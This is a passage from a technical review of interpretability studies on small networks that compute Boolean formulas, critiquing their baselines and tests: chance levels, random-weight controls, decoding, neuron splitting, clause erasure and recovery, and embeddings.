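Fixed row totals can lower the chance level as well as raise it. If every positive neuron had exactly 16 positive weights on 32 variables, a random clause would have the 4P pattern in

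(16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ≈ 5.1%

of the rows instead of 6.25%, because each positive weight leaves fewer for the other three variables. The test can also be too strict. A neuron that has positive weights on every clause variable is in the code of every clause, but no swap can change its row, so it adds nothing to the difference between real and shuffled matrices.

Adler and colleagues do not report either kind of shuffle. With few clauses, the high counts would very probably still exceed chance under both, given the close match between partners' columns and the result for negated variables. With 64 clauses, 4P is less than twice as common as expected by chance, so the choice of baseline could affect the conclusion.

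### Untrained networks

Another baseline is to apply the same analysis to a network with random weights. This adds little for sign counts in a first layer, because standard starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. Adler and colleagues found that the counts at the start of training were about what random signs would produce.

Comparing results with untrained networks matters more when the theoretical chance level is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper shows a similar result for the language model BERT. Even when BERT's weights were entirely random, a simple classifier could use its activations to predict the sentiment of film reviews with better than trivial accuracy. A random network can pass on information from its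 input, so a result well above chance may be no better than a random network's.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies this control to features in the signs of language models' internal dimensions. A feature that does no better than chance gets a score of 0.5 in the paper.

| Model | Score, random weights | Score, trained | Features scoring at least 0.75 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
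| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

The trained models are clearly better, but comparing them with 0.5 would have exaggerated the difference. For Mistral, more than half of the apparent advantage over chance was already present with random weights. The paper attributes this to similarities between the input embeddings, which random transformations partly preserve.

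Summary scores can fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, and automatic ratings of how interpretable those features are. Autoencoders trained on random networks also got ratings that seemed meaningful.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a test a low bar, and this also applies to codes. A network with random weights has learned nothing, not even which inputs tend to be on together. In the clause-number experiment, every example had at least three variables from the same clause turned on, even when the answer was "false", so training on the same inputs with shuffled labels would again be the stronger control.

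### A lineup for heat maps

*Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) describes a graphical test, modelled on a police lineup, for patterns that people find by eye. A viewer sees 20 pictures, one made from the real data and 19 decoys made under the assumption that the pattern doesn't exist, and picks the one that differs most from the rest. If the real data had no special structure, the viewer would pick the real picture with probability 1/20, so a correct choice has a p-value of 0.05.

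Several viewers can give stronger evidence than one. If k out of K viewers choose the real picture, the p-value is the probability that a binomial variable with K trials and success rate 1/20 is at least k. (The paper prints "at most k", but its example of a unanimous choice requires "at least".) For three correct choices out of five, the p-value is about 0.0012.

The calculation treats the viewers as independent, which is doubtful if they all see the same real picture. A picture without real structure may look striking to everyone by accident. With ten trained networks per setting, each viewer could judge a picture from a different network.

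For a heat map of W1, decoys that show the same weights grouped by shuffled clauses are better than random matrices. All 20 pictures then contain the same cells, so a viewer can find the real one only by how well the columns match within groups. With random matrices as decoys, a viewer might instead pick out the trained network by its idle neurons or a few very dark cells.

Viewers must not have seen the real picture before, which excludes anyone who has read the paper that contains it. Buja and colleagues also suggest a warm-up, named after the Rorschach inkblot test, in which analysts look at decoys to learn how often they see patterns in noise. Using more decoys makes a lucky guess less likely. *Graphical Inference for Infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) introduces the lineup with six maps of cancer deaths, only one of which is real. A viewer guessing at random would have a one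 in six chance of picking the real map, so one correct answer would provide little evidence.

*Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (Cook, Hofmann and Majumder, 2013) later put the lineup in a form that can be compared directly with conventional tests. For clauses of four variables, the 4P count already provides a conventional test and needs no viewers. A lineup would be more useful for patterns that nobody has yet defined precisely enough to count.

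### How many 4P rows fit

At all three widths, training error started to build up when the number of clauses reached roughly the number of hidden neurons. Adler and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how many 4P patterns fit in the weights. They argue that about half of a positive neuron's weights have to be negative to suppress responses to variables from different clauses, which leaves less room for 4P patterns.

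Let n be the number of hidden neurons, d the number of inputs, ρ the share of neurons that are positive, and K the number of clauses. There are ρn positive neurons, each with about d/2 positive weights, so together they have ρnd/2. Each 4P pattern uses four, which leaves room for ρnd/8 patterns. Dividing by the number of clauses gives

4P rows per clause ≈ ndρ / (8K)

With 32 neurons, 32 inputs, half of the neurons positive and 32 clauses, the average is (32 × 32 × ½) / (8 × 32) = 2. The trained networks averaged almost exactly 2. Adler and colleagues found that error began to accumulate once the average fell below a value between 1.5 and 2.

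The estimate works less well as a general limit. For a network with 32 neurons, 16 of them positive, it gives the following values. The row for 128 clauses is an extrapolation beyond the experiment.

| Clauses | Estimated maximum per clause | Chance level, equal signs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 32 | 2 | 1 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 128 | 0.5 | 1 |

With two clauses, the estimate is twice the number of positive neurons, because it counts positive weights on variables that the formula doesn't use. With eight separate clauses, the estimate is a true upper bound as long as half of the weights in each row are positive. Each row then has 16 positive weights, enough for four complete clauses.

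The assumption that each positive weight serves only one 4P pattern becomes less accurate as the number of clauses grows. At 64 clauses, each variable belongs to eight clauses on average, and a positive weight on it can contribute to all eight. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore this overlap and suspect that it explains why the networks slightly exceed the estimate there. The overlap matters more than this suggests, because at 64 clauses the estimated maximum only equals the number of 4P rows in a matrix of random signs, and with more clauses it would fall below that number. The formula is therefore better read as a rough estimate for moderate numbers of clauses than as a strict limit.

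The formula does explain why error started at the same ratio of clauses to neurons at all three widths. When n = K, it reduces to dρ/8, which is 2 for 32 inputs regardless of the number of neurons. It also predicts that a network with 64 inputs could handle about twice as many clauses as neurons before reaching the same threshold. The experiments always used 32 inputs, so they can't show whether what matters is the number of 4P rows or the number of neurons per clause.

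A threshold of two rows also means different things at different widths:

| Hidden neurons | Expected 4P rows per clause by chance | Clauses expected to have none |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 32 | 1 | 36% |
| 64 | 2 | 13% |

Two rows per clause is four times the chance level with 16 neurons, but equal to it with 64. A random matrix with 64 rows would therefore meet the threshold on average, yet it would not be expected to compute the formula, so the average can't be enough by itself. Adler and colleagues also counted the clauses without any 4P row. This number followed the training error closely, though the networks tolerated a few such clauses. They saw no sign that overlap between codes prevented the networks from learning.

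They conclude that the networks have no alternative once codes no longer fit, but the 3P1N approximation they themselves describe seems to be at least a partial alternative. The highest training error in their graph is about 12%, while guessing would give 50%. Even the most crowded networks, with four times as many clauses as neurons, got most of their examples right.

### Network size and error

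In another experiment, Adler and colleagues kept the number of clauses at 64 and varied the width of the hidden layer. Wider networks had more 4P rows per clause and lower error, and the two measures were closely related. They propose that larger networks make fewer errors because they have room for more codes, which would explain a scaling law, the regular decrease in error as networks grow.

The explanation is plausible, but the match between the curves is weak evidence for it. The number of 4P rows increases with width even in a random matrix, which has one per clause for every 16 positive neurons. Any quantity that grows with the number of neurons would have risen as the error fell. Relative to chance, 4P became less common as the networks grew, dropping from about twice the random count to almost 1.7 times.

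Clause size also matters. Adler and colleagues report that networks trained on two-variable clauses can handle many more clauses, which they attribute to greater overlap between them. In the four-variable experiments, errors began at about one clause per neuron, so these networks did very little error-free computation in superposition.

### How the patterns emerge during training

To see when codes appear, Adler and colleagues tracked networks with 32 neurons and four clauses over 20 epochs of training. They recorded the counts five times per epoch during the first three epochs, when the weights change fastest, and averaged the counts over ten runs.

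At first, 2P2N was the most common pattern, as expected by chance. The number of 4P rows among the positive neurons rose sharply before the end of the first epoch and stopped rising after the second, when the error was still about 55%. In the negative neurons, 2P2N became more common early on, but 3N1P later replaced much of it, and the error disappeared only then.

(Adler and colleagues' text twice gives the later pattern as 3P1N. The caption of their figure has 3N1P, as do their counts for fully trained networks, and only 3N1P fits the weights of −1, −1, −1 and +2 that they describe for negative neurons.)

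An error of 55% is odd for a task with two equally common answers, since a network that always gave the same answer would be wrong only half the time. The curve may show cross-entropy loss instead. A network that always outputs one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so a loss of 0.55 would mean the network had learned a little.

Either way, having the 4P rows in place was not enough for the network to solve the task. It is less certain that the switch to 3N1P in the negative neurons caused the later improvement, because the sizes of the weights, the biases and the output weights were also changing, and sign counts don't capture these changes. For example, suppose there is no output bias and the sigmoid's input on a "true" example is 0.2. Multiplying all the output weights by ten raises the input to 2 and reduces the loss on this example from about 0.60 to 0.13 without changing any signs.

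### Correlation and cause

The link between codes and accuracy is weakened in all of these experiments because the number of codes and the error could both depend on something else. Adding clauses makes the task harder and also leaves less room for codes. Adding neurons does the reverse, and longer training changes everything in the network at once.

The neuron-splitting experiments by Kong and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of crowding, because splitting changes the number of neurons but not the task or the number of non-zero weights. Accuracy rose most where neurons had been most scarce. A comparison network with as many neurons and non-zero weights, but whose inputs were not separated, generally did worse. This suggests that the benefit comes partly from adding neurons and partly from having fewer features collide in the same neuron.

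More 4P rows may not have produced the improvement. Even a random split made the network with eight neurons and eight clauses more accurate. If such a split gives each of two new neurons 16 of the 32 inputs, there is only about a 10% chance that all four variables of a given clause go to the same new neuron. With eight original neurons, a clause would have on average about 0.8 new neurons connected to all four of its variables, and about 43% of clauses would have none. A neuron needs all four connections to have the 4P pattern, so the average number of possible 4P rows per clause was well below the supposed threshold of 1.5 to 2.

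There is a simple way to compute a clause without any 4P row. Two neurons can each handle half of it:

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1)

The sum is 2 when all four variables are on and at most 1 otherwise, so an output threshold of 1.5 separates the two cases. Nobody has reported whether the randomly split networks learned this solution, but counting 4P rows would not detect it.

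## Testing whether the network uses the codes

A pattern can occur far more often than chance would predict and still have little effect on the output. If a clause has 14 code rows but 12 of the corresponding neurons have output weights close to zero, the count is still 14, although the other two neurons produce nearly all of the effect. Matching weights can also be a by-product of training, because "true" examples produce them even in neurons the network doesn't need.

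Better evidence has to come from the network's behaviour. A researcher can trace single inputs through the neurons, decode the answer from the code rows alone, change the network and measure the effect, or use the codes to predict behaviour that nobody has observed. Each test is harder to pass than the one before.

### Tracing single inputs

Each neuron's contribution to the answer is a single number, vᵢhᵢ. Adler and colleagues traced these contributions for four inputs to their two-clause network with negated variables.

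Two of the traces cover the first clause, (x8 AND x17 AND x20 AND NOT x28). Turning on x28 instead of x1 lowered the output from 0.9999 to 0.0015. Undoing the sigmoid with ln(y/(1 − y)) gives totals of about 9.2 and −6.5, so swapping one input for another lowered the total by almost 16.

While the clause was satisfied, its code rows (neurons 1, 3, 4 and 6) were active and the negative neurons were mostly inactive. Turning on x28 reversed this. Suppression can only reduce the code rows' contributions to zero. Unless the output bias is strongly negative, the rest of the drop in the output must come from the negative neurons, so the positive code explains only part of this answer.

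Judged by sign, the second clause's code is {1, 2, 3, 5}, which shares half of its neurons (1 and 3) with the first clause's code, also four neurons long. But the traces show that when the second clause was satisfied, most of the positive contribution came from neurons 2 and 5, because this clause has smaller weights in the shared rows. The two codes therefore overlap much less in use than their signs suggest.

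In a network with one hidden layer, a trace is a modest causal test. Neurons in the same layer don't affect one another, so deleting neuron i would lower the total for that input by exactly vᵢhᵢ. However, deleting a neuron removes its weights on every clause, and neurons 1 and 3 serve both clauses. The effect of changing a neuron's weights on only one clause is harder to work out from the trace, because the ReLU makes it depend on the other active inputs. The four traces also come from a network with only 16 neurons and two clauses, so they can't show what happens when codes are crowded.

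### Decoding positions from the code rows

Adler and colleagues ran a broader test on the task of detecting four consecutive 1s. The network had 128 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one yes-or-no output. Each input had six 1s within a stretch of eight positions. About half of the inputs contained a run of four, and the rest were built around four neighbouring positions with only three on. After 20 epochs on 10,000 examples, the training loss was zero and the test accuracy was 99%.

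A run can start in 125 places, so the task amounts to an OR of 125 overlapping ANDs. The columns need no sorting because neighbouring inputs are already side by side. In the map of positive neurons, most rows consist of blocks of four positive weights separated by negative ones. A positive neuron counts as a code row for a position if its weights on the four inputs starting at that position are all positive.

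Each position had 12.77 code rows on average, and two codes shared an average of 2.35. Seventy neurons were code rows for at least one position. With random signs, 70 neurons would give each position about 4.4 code rows, so these codes are roughly three times as long as expected by chance. Two codes of this length placed at random among 70 neurons would share 2.33 rows, so the overlap is about what chance would produce. Every code row had a negative bias, as an AND requires. On average, a position's code rows made up only 18% of the 70 neurons but supplied 64% of the contributions, and the other 36% came from outside the code.

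The researchers then wrote a decoder that sees only the activations of the positive neurons. It reports a run at a given position if every code row for that position has an activation of at least

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ − |b| − 1.9m

where w₁ to w₄ are the neuron's weights on the four inputs, |b| is the size of its negative bias, and m is its largest weight within a window of eight inputs. Without the last term, the threshold would be the activation that the run causes by itself. The last term allows for the other two active inputs, which often have negative weights.

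This allowance is generous. If the four weights are 1, the bias is −0.6 and m is 1, the threshold is 1.5. Three of the four inputs produce 2.4, so this row would accept an incomplete run unless other active inputs lowered the sum. The decoder can reject such runs only because it requires every code row to reach its threshold, so it also misses a real run whenever a single row does not.

Adler and colleagues trained 50 networks and tested each on 2,000 new inputs:

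| | Network | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0.71% | 6.82% |
| False negatives | 1.65% | 7.66% |
| Exact set of positions found | – | 82.63% |

On the yes-or-no question, the decoder made about six times as many errors as the network, but it was right about 93% of the time without any negative neurons. It gave the exact positions for about 72% of the inputs that contain a run. This figure excludes the half of the test inputs that have no run, because a decoder that never reported a run would get all of those right. Many of the errors were small. In a sample of 40 inputs, the decoder got seven wrong, and in four of these it found part of a longer run or was off by one position.

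This is good evidence that the code rows contain the positions of the runs, which were not in the training labels. The decoder is also too simple to have learned the task itself, as a trained classifier could have. But the factor of 1.9 was set by hand, and the paper gives no derivation for it. The decoder also needs activations, although the method is presented as a static reading of weights. A useful control would be to extract "codes" from an untrained network in the same way and run the same decoder on them, because even random rows with four positive weights respond more strongly when those four inputs are on.

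Failed decoding would also be hard to interpret, because a simple decoder can score poorly even when the information is present. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) defines a feature as linearly represented if some weighted sum of the activations always stays within a small error of the feature's value. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which this definition is too strict. A single number z = f₁ − f₂ can store two features that are rarely on together. ReLU(z) recovers the first and ReLU(−z) the second, except when both are on. A weighted sum can't do this, because if it gives 1 for the first feature alone, it gives −1 instead of 0 for the second alone.

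In either case, decoding shows only what information is present. The output unit could ignore it.

### Splitting neurons

Kong and colleagues split the neurons of their crowded eight-clause network. Each half kept the original neuron's bias and output weight, and the researchers removed a few of the smallest weights to make up for the extra output weights.

Even random splits improved accuracy, so Kong and colleagues conclude that a main cause of the improvement is fewer collisions between features, not precise assignment. In their theoretical argument, a collision occurs whenever one neuron is connected to all the variables of two clauses. Counting collisions this way in the eight-clause example gives a different impression. The last two columns do not account for the few removed weights, and the values for the random split are averages.

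| Network | Accuracy | Neuron–clause pairs with all four connections | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight neurons, no split | 78.7% | 64 | 224 |
| Sixteen neurons, clauses kept together | 99.4% | 64 | 96 |
| Sixteen neurons, random split | 88.7% | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The random split removes almost every collision, while keeping clauses together removes only 57% of them. If collisions of this kind were the main obstacle, the random split should have produced the larger gain, but it produced less than half as much. A complete code row requires neurons that receive a whole clause as input, which the random split lacks.

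Kong and colleagues' formula points to the same problem. A random split into two needs more than 2³ · ln(C/ε) original neurons to keep at least one fully connected neuron for each of C four-variable clauses, with a failure probability of at most ε. For eight clauses and ε = 0.05, that means at least 41 neurons, but the example had only eight.

But the random split did help, so complete codes can't be the only thing that matters. Neurons can share the calculation of a clause, and partial overlaps, which the collision count ignores, probably became less harmful too. Room for complete codes still seems to help a great deal in this task. On image data, where nobody knows the right groups, random splits did as well as splits by cluster.

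In separate runs with eight clauses, the average cosine similarity between neurons' weight vectors fell from 0.29 to 0.15 after splitting by clause and to 0.17 after random splitting. This fall is weaker evidence of reduced interference than it seems, because splitting roughly halves the similarity even without further training. Two halves of the same neuron have no inputs in common, and randomly chosen halves of different neurons share only a quarter of all inputs.

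The second is a comparison on CIFAR-100 with networks whose copied neurons could share inputs. Starting from eight neurons, the original network reached 57.8%, the version with overlapping inputs 64.8%, and the version with separate inputs 65.8%. Most of the gain at this width therefore didn't require separating the inputs. Separation mattered more with 32 neurons, where the overlapping version (76.0%) did slightly worse than the original (76.4%) and the separated version did better (77.1%).

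More basically, the splits do not directly test the codes in the original network. Splitting the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) between its two inputs gives ReLU(x1 − 1) + ReLU(x2 − 1), which is zero for every Boolean input, so the split removes the AND. The network then has to be retrained, and in this example the researchers trained it for 1,000 epochs before the split and 1,000 after. The final accuracy measures what a network of the new shape can learn. Accuracy measured immediately after the split would be more informative about the original codes.

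### Swapping and rebuilding codes

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, intervened more directly on a network trained for a different toy task. The network had 100 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and 100 outputs, and was trained to compute the ReLU of each input, with only about two inputs non-zero at a time. It learned only half of the functions when trained with the usual squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well with the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily.

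Each input had a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. The weights fell into two distinct groups, averaging 0.34 inside the codes and −0.02 outside, so it was easy to tell which neurons belonged to a code.

To test whether the outputs depend on these codes, the researchers took the activations produced by one input and placed them on the neurons of another input's code. They did this for every pair of codes of the same length. The strongest output was always the one for the second input. The answer is therefore determined by which neurons are active, and their exact activation values hardly matter.

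They then discarded the individual weights and rebuilt the first layer from the codes, using one value for all weights inside a code and another for all weights outside. They set the second layer to a scaled pseudoinverse of the first, which is roughly the matrix that best undoes it. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained one, compared with 28 times for a network that computes half the functions and ignores the others.

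This network depends on codes with little overlap, but many sets of codes would work. Artificial codes of five neurons each, with every neuron used equally often and overlaps kept small, gave a loss 1.12 times the original. Without the step that reduced overlaps, the loss was 1.67 times the original, or 1.90 times if the neurons were also used unequally.

An earlier version of the task shows why such checks are needed. The network did better than one that ignores half of the functions, which looked like computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation*, the 2025 paper on that version, traced this result to a connection that bypassed the hidden layer. The connection had in effect mixed other inputs into the target values, and the network used this mixture.

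These results don't carry over directly to Boolean formulas. Here each code belongs to one input, so nothing has to be combined. The coding hypothesis for DNF formulas is that inputs to the same clause have matching weights. The swap test also needs an output for each feature, and a single yes-or-no output doesn't indicate which clause the network has detected. The rebuilding test would be easier to adapt. One could fill the code cells of W1 with one value and all other cells with another, fit a few numbers for the biases and output weights, and measure accuracy. If the rebuilt network were nearly as accurate as the original, the codes would almost completely describe what the original had learned.

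### Erasing a clause and watching it return

If a network's knowledge of a clause lies in its code, an erasure method that leaves the code in place should be easy to undo. Kodama and colleagues tested three methods on networks with four to eight clauses:

- Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the target clause.
- The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to do better on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.
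- Distillation trains a new network from a random start to imitate the old one, without using examples of the target clause.

They tuned each method so that the network no longer detected the target clause but still detected the others as well as possible. Then they trained the resulting networks for up to 60 steps (the paper also calls them epochs) with a low learning rate. A clause counted as recovered when the network output "true" for 80% of the inputs that satisfied it. The table gives the median number of steps to recovery, which can only cover networks that recovered the clause, and the percentage of networks that never did.

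| Method | Further training on | Clauses with separate variables | Clauses that share variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Target clause | 7 steps, 0% failed | 6 steps, 0% failed |
| Gradient ascent | Other clauses | 37 steps, 54% failed | 25 steps, 17% failed |
| Gradient ascent | All clauses | 9 steps, 0% failed | 8 steps, 0% failed |
| Task vector | Target clause | 10 steps, 0% failed | 5 steps, 0% failed |
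| Task vector | Other clauses | 14 steps, 17% failed | 6 steps, 0% failed |
| Task vector | All clauses | 10 steps, 0% failed | 6 steps, 0% failed |
| Distillation | Target clause | 17 steps, 0% failed | 14 steps, 0% failed |
| Distillation | Other clauses | 100% failed | 59 steps, 94% failed |
| Distillation | All clauses | 100% failed | 100% failed |

In the rows for training on other clauses, the target clause often came back after gradient ascent or task-vector erasure, although the new training data didn't contain it. It almost never came back after distillation.

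The first two methods hardly changed the weight maps. Their largest average cosine distances, 0.002 for gradient ascent and 0.017 for the task-vector method, correspond to angles of only about 4 and 11 degrees. The maps therefore still showed the clause's code after the network had stopped responding to the clause, so they were not a reliable guide to the network's current behaviour.

A small change can produce this mismatch. Suppose a clause has eight code rows with weights of 1 and output weights of 1.5. If the total on a satisfied input is 2, the output is 0.88. Lowering all the clause's weights in these rows by 0.05 reduces the total by 8 × 4 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 2.4, and the output falls to 0.40. The cosine distance is zero because all four weights in each row have shrunk by the same proportion. The measure also leaves out the biases and output weights.

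### What the recovery can and can't establish

The recovery times for training on the target clause alone are probably misleading. All of these examples are "true", so a network can reach 80% by answering "true" more often. Distilled networks had never been shown the clause, yet all of them passed the test, in a median of 17 steps. They all failed when the training data included all clauses. Measuring false-positive rates during recovery would show how much of the apparent learning was a shift towards "true". Such a shift could also have aided recovery after training on other clauses, especially where the erasure had pushed the total just below the threshold.

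Kodama and colleagues tested whether small, roughly random changes had undone a shallow erasure, or whether training had moved the weights back along the direction of the erasure. For each neuron and clause, they compared the weight change during recovery with the change during erasure and calculated the fraction of the recovery that lay along the same line. After task-vector erasure and training on other clauses, this fraction was between 0.96 and 1.00 on average. Random directions would give about 0.42 for clauses of four variables, so random drift is a poor explanation.

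But the weights could line up in this way without the network retaining anything of the old code, because the variables of a clause have interchangeable roles. If erasure lowers all four weights by the same amount and later training raises them all by the same amount, the fraction is exactly 1. It would also be 1 if training moved the weights further in the direction of the erasure, since the measure ignores whether the weights move back or further away. Comparing each recovery with the erasure of a different neuron would show how much of the agreement is specific to the code.

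The distances for distilled networks, between 0.97 and 1.01, need a similar check, because Kodama and colleagues describe no procedure for matching the new network's neurons to the old ones. Suppose half of the positive neurons have four positive weights on a clause and the other half have four negative ones, all of equal size. If these neurons were shuffled and compared with the originals, about half of the pairs would have a cosine distance of 0 and the rest a distance of 2. The average would be about 1, so an exact copy with its neurons reordered would look as different from the original as the distilled networks did. The right comparison would pair the neurons to maximise total similarity, then do the same for two unrelated networks as a baseline, because even unrelated networks show some similarity under the best pairing.

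Even with good matching, distillation would be an imperfect control, because the new network differs from the others in both its starting weights and its training data. The contrast does show that the first two methods left something behind, but not that it was a code, since any theory would predict an easy return if the weights had barely moved.

The coding hypothesis would need to make a more specific prediction, such as that a clause returns sooner if its code shares more neurons with the codes of the clauses used for training. Recovery was faster and more reliable when clauses had variables in common, but sharing variables is different from sharing neurons. A researcher could count the shared neurons before the recovery training, rank the clauses by expected recovery time and then compare the ranking with the actual recovery times.

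### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation can pass the same demanding tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then assigned logic gates to the neurons in each circuit in every way consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

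They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They tested each match causally by replacing a neuron's value with its value from another input, and counted the match as perfect if the output always changed as the algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

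In further experiments with two to five neurons per layer, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal match of this kind, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four functions.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation could easily fit by coincidence. A DNF formula with 16 variables rules out many more explanations. But codes are inherently redundant. If any four of a clause's six code rows are enough to detect it, 22 different sets of rows will do, and a search for circuits could return any of them. Different logical descriptions can also fit a network equally well. For example, the formula for the AND-of-ORs network has an equivalent form with an AND for each clause.

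Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this is a problem. One answer is that an explanation only has to let us predict and control behaviour, so several can be acceptable, just as physicists use more than one formulation of mechanics. Another is that an explanation must meet many different criteria. In both cases, codes should be judged against a specific alternative.

### Breaking the match between columns

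Alternatively, the weights on each variable may matter while the match between partners' weights does not. The most obvious test would be to delete the code. For (x3 AND x11) in the 16-input network, this means setting 12 cells to zero, two in each of the six code rows. Deleting whole rows would also disrupt other clauses, because these neurons are used for those too. Adler and colleagues, Kong and colleagues, and Kodama and colleagues do not report such a test.

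The result would mean little without a matched control, because removing large positive weights on x3 and x11 from positive neurons is bound to make a "true" answer to that pair less likely, whatever the mechanism. A control that removes equally large weights on other variables in the same rows would show whether the damage is specific to the clause. Reversing the signs of the code cells and the control cells, instead of removing them, would keep all the magnitudes the same.

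To test whether the match between the weights on x3 and x11 matters, the experimenter would first scale every row by the size of its output weight, then shuffle the weights on x11 among the positive neurons, leaving x3 alone. The x11 column would keep the same weights, but they would no longer line up with those on x3. As a control, the experimenter would apply the same shuffle to both columns. This would also disturb their relation to the biases and the other clauses, but the two columns would still match each other.

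For each version, the experimenter would need to measure missed clauses and false positives, both for the clause in question and for the others. Because codes are redundant, breaking one or two rows may have little effect, so it would be best to increase the number of broken rows step by step. If the network uses the codes, shuffling one column should impair detection of (x3 AND x11) much more than shuffling both columns together. If the damage is about the same, the matching columns are probably a by-product of training.

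## Networks with embeddings, several outputs or more layers

A sorted heat map works only if its columns stand for features, which is rare outside toy tasks. A language model, for instance, turns each word into hundreds or thousands of numbers before the first hidden layer, and most of these numbers have no obvious meaning on their own. Reordering columns that correspond to these numbers will not put related features side by side. The columns first have to be converted back into features, which is easy for a known linear embedding but much harder inside a deep network.

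### Undoing an embedding

Suppose the features f pass through a linear map C0, called an embedding, before they reach the hidden layer. The network then receives x = C0 f, and its hidden neurons compute

ReLU(W1 C0 f + b)

The product W1C0 has one row per neuron and one column per feature. It is the exact map from features to neuron inputs, so Adler and colleagues sort and filter it as they would W1. If the embedding also adds a constant vector c, the biases become W1c + b.

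Two features are enough to show how different the matrices can look. Let the embedding replace f1 and f2 with their sum and their difference:

x1 = f1 + f2 and x2 = f1 − f2

A positive neuron for (f1 AND f2) should compute ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1), which equals ReLU(x1 − 1). A negative neuron that detects f1 without f2 should compute ReLU(f1 − f2), which equals ReLU(x2).

| Neuron | Row of W1 | Row of W1C0 |
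|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Negative | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |

In W1, each neuron seems to use one input and ignore the other. The product shows the familiar patterns, with matching weights in the positive neuron and opposite signs in the negative one. The sizes of the raw weights can also mislead. If the positive neuron's weights on the two features were 1 and 0.8, its row of W1 would be (0.9, 0.1), so two nearly equal weights would look like one large and one small.

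The embedding in this example is a small Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose columns are all perpendicular. If a neuron had a weight of 1 on two of 16 features and 0 on the rest, its row of W1 would contain eight zeros and eight weights of 1/8 or −1/8. Real rows have weights on many features, and their contributions add up to what looks like noise.

Adler and colleagues trained networks with a Hadamard embedding and with a random one. In both cases, the raw W1 looked random and its largest weights were misleading, but the codes were visible in W1C0. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the same thing on their task of computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. They added a fixed random embedding with 1,000 dimensions, retrained the network and multiplied the embedding out. The codes again had five to seven neurons, and swapping activations between codes of equal length moved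 the strongest output as expected for 99.9% of pairs.

Multiplying by a Hadamard matrix can't create matching columns, because its columns are perpendicular and a random W1 would leave the columns of W1C0 unrelated. If the embedding is learned, however, training may give x3 and x11 almost the same direction in C0, and their columns in W1C0 would then match even if W1 were random. To check for this, the experimenter can multiply C0 by random matrices of the same size as W1. If the partners match equally well in those products, the embedding alone accounts for the match.

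### Several outputs

In a network with a single output, the sign of a neuron's output weight determines which map its row belongs in. A neuron can push one output towards "true" and another towards "false" when there are several, so it may be positive for one formula and negative for another.

Adler and colleagues assign each neuron to the output for which it has the largest positive weight, then sort the entries in its row by the clauses of that output's formula. A neuron with output weights of 3 for formula A and −1 for formula B goes to A. Neighbouring rows can therefore have their columns in different orders, so each row needs a label for its output.

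The rule doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of the rows, because rescaling a row divides all of the neuron's output weights by the same positive number. But it assigns each neuron to exactly one formula, which may be wrong. A neuron with output weights of 2.1 and 2.0 probably serves both formulas, and one with only negative output weights belongs to neither and needs a separate map.

With 32 inputs and 32 hidden neurons, networks with two outputs reached 97.30% accuracy, and networks with three reached 95.05%. With four outputs, the error was close to one third. That is better than guessing on balanced labels, but the network has not really learned the task, and its weights may not contain a solution to visualise.

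A shortage of neurons could explain the jump. An equal split would give each output 16 neurons in the two-output network, about 11 with three outputs and eight with four. A neuron can ease the shortage by being positive for one formula and negative for another, but only if the same row of weights suits both. Training could also have become harder for some other reason. Giving the four-output network more neurons would help distinguish between these explanations.

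Choosing an order for each row gives the analyst more freedom than choosing one order for the whole matrix. Suppose each output has a formula of eight separate four-variable clauses, and the analyst picks whichever order makes a row look best. Even if all the signs are random, this raises the number of 4P patterns:

| Orders to choose from | Expected 4P patterns in the best order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
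| 2 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1.22 |

With four outputs, choosing each row's output by eye would more than double the count even if the network had learned no structure. The rule prevents this because it sorts each row using only the output weights, not the row itself. It no longer does so if the analyst moves a few ambiguous rows to the output where they look better.

One suitable control is to sort every row by the clauses of a wrong output. In the two-output network, this made the rows look random. Assigning rows to outputs at random is a weaker control, because with two outputs about half the rows would keep their correct order. A stricter control is to shuffle the variable names in each formula and repeat the entire procedure, including any decisions about ambiguous rows.

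### Deeper layers

In a deep network, every layer after the first receives features in the form that the previous layer gave them. Adler and colleagues propose that each weight matrix is approximately a product of two parts:

Wᵢ ≈ CᵢDᵢ

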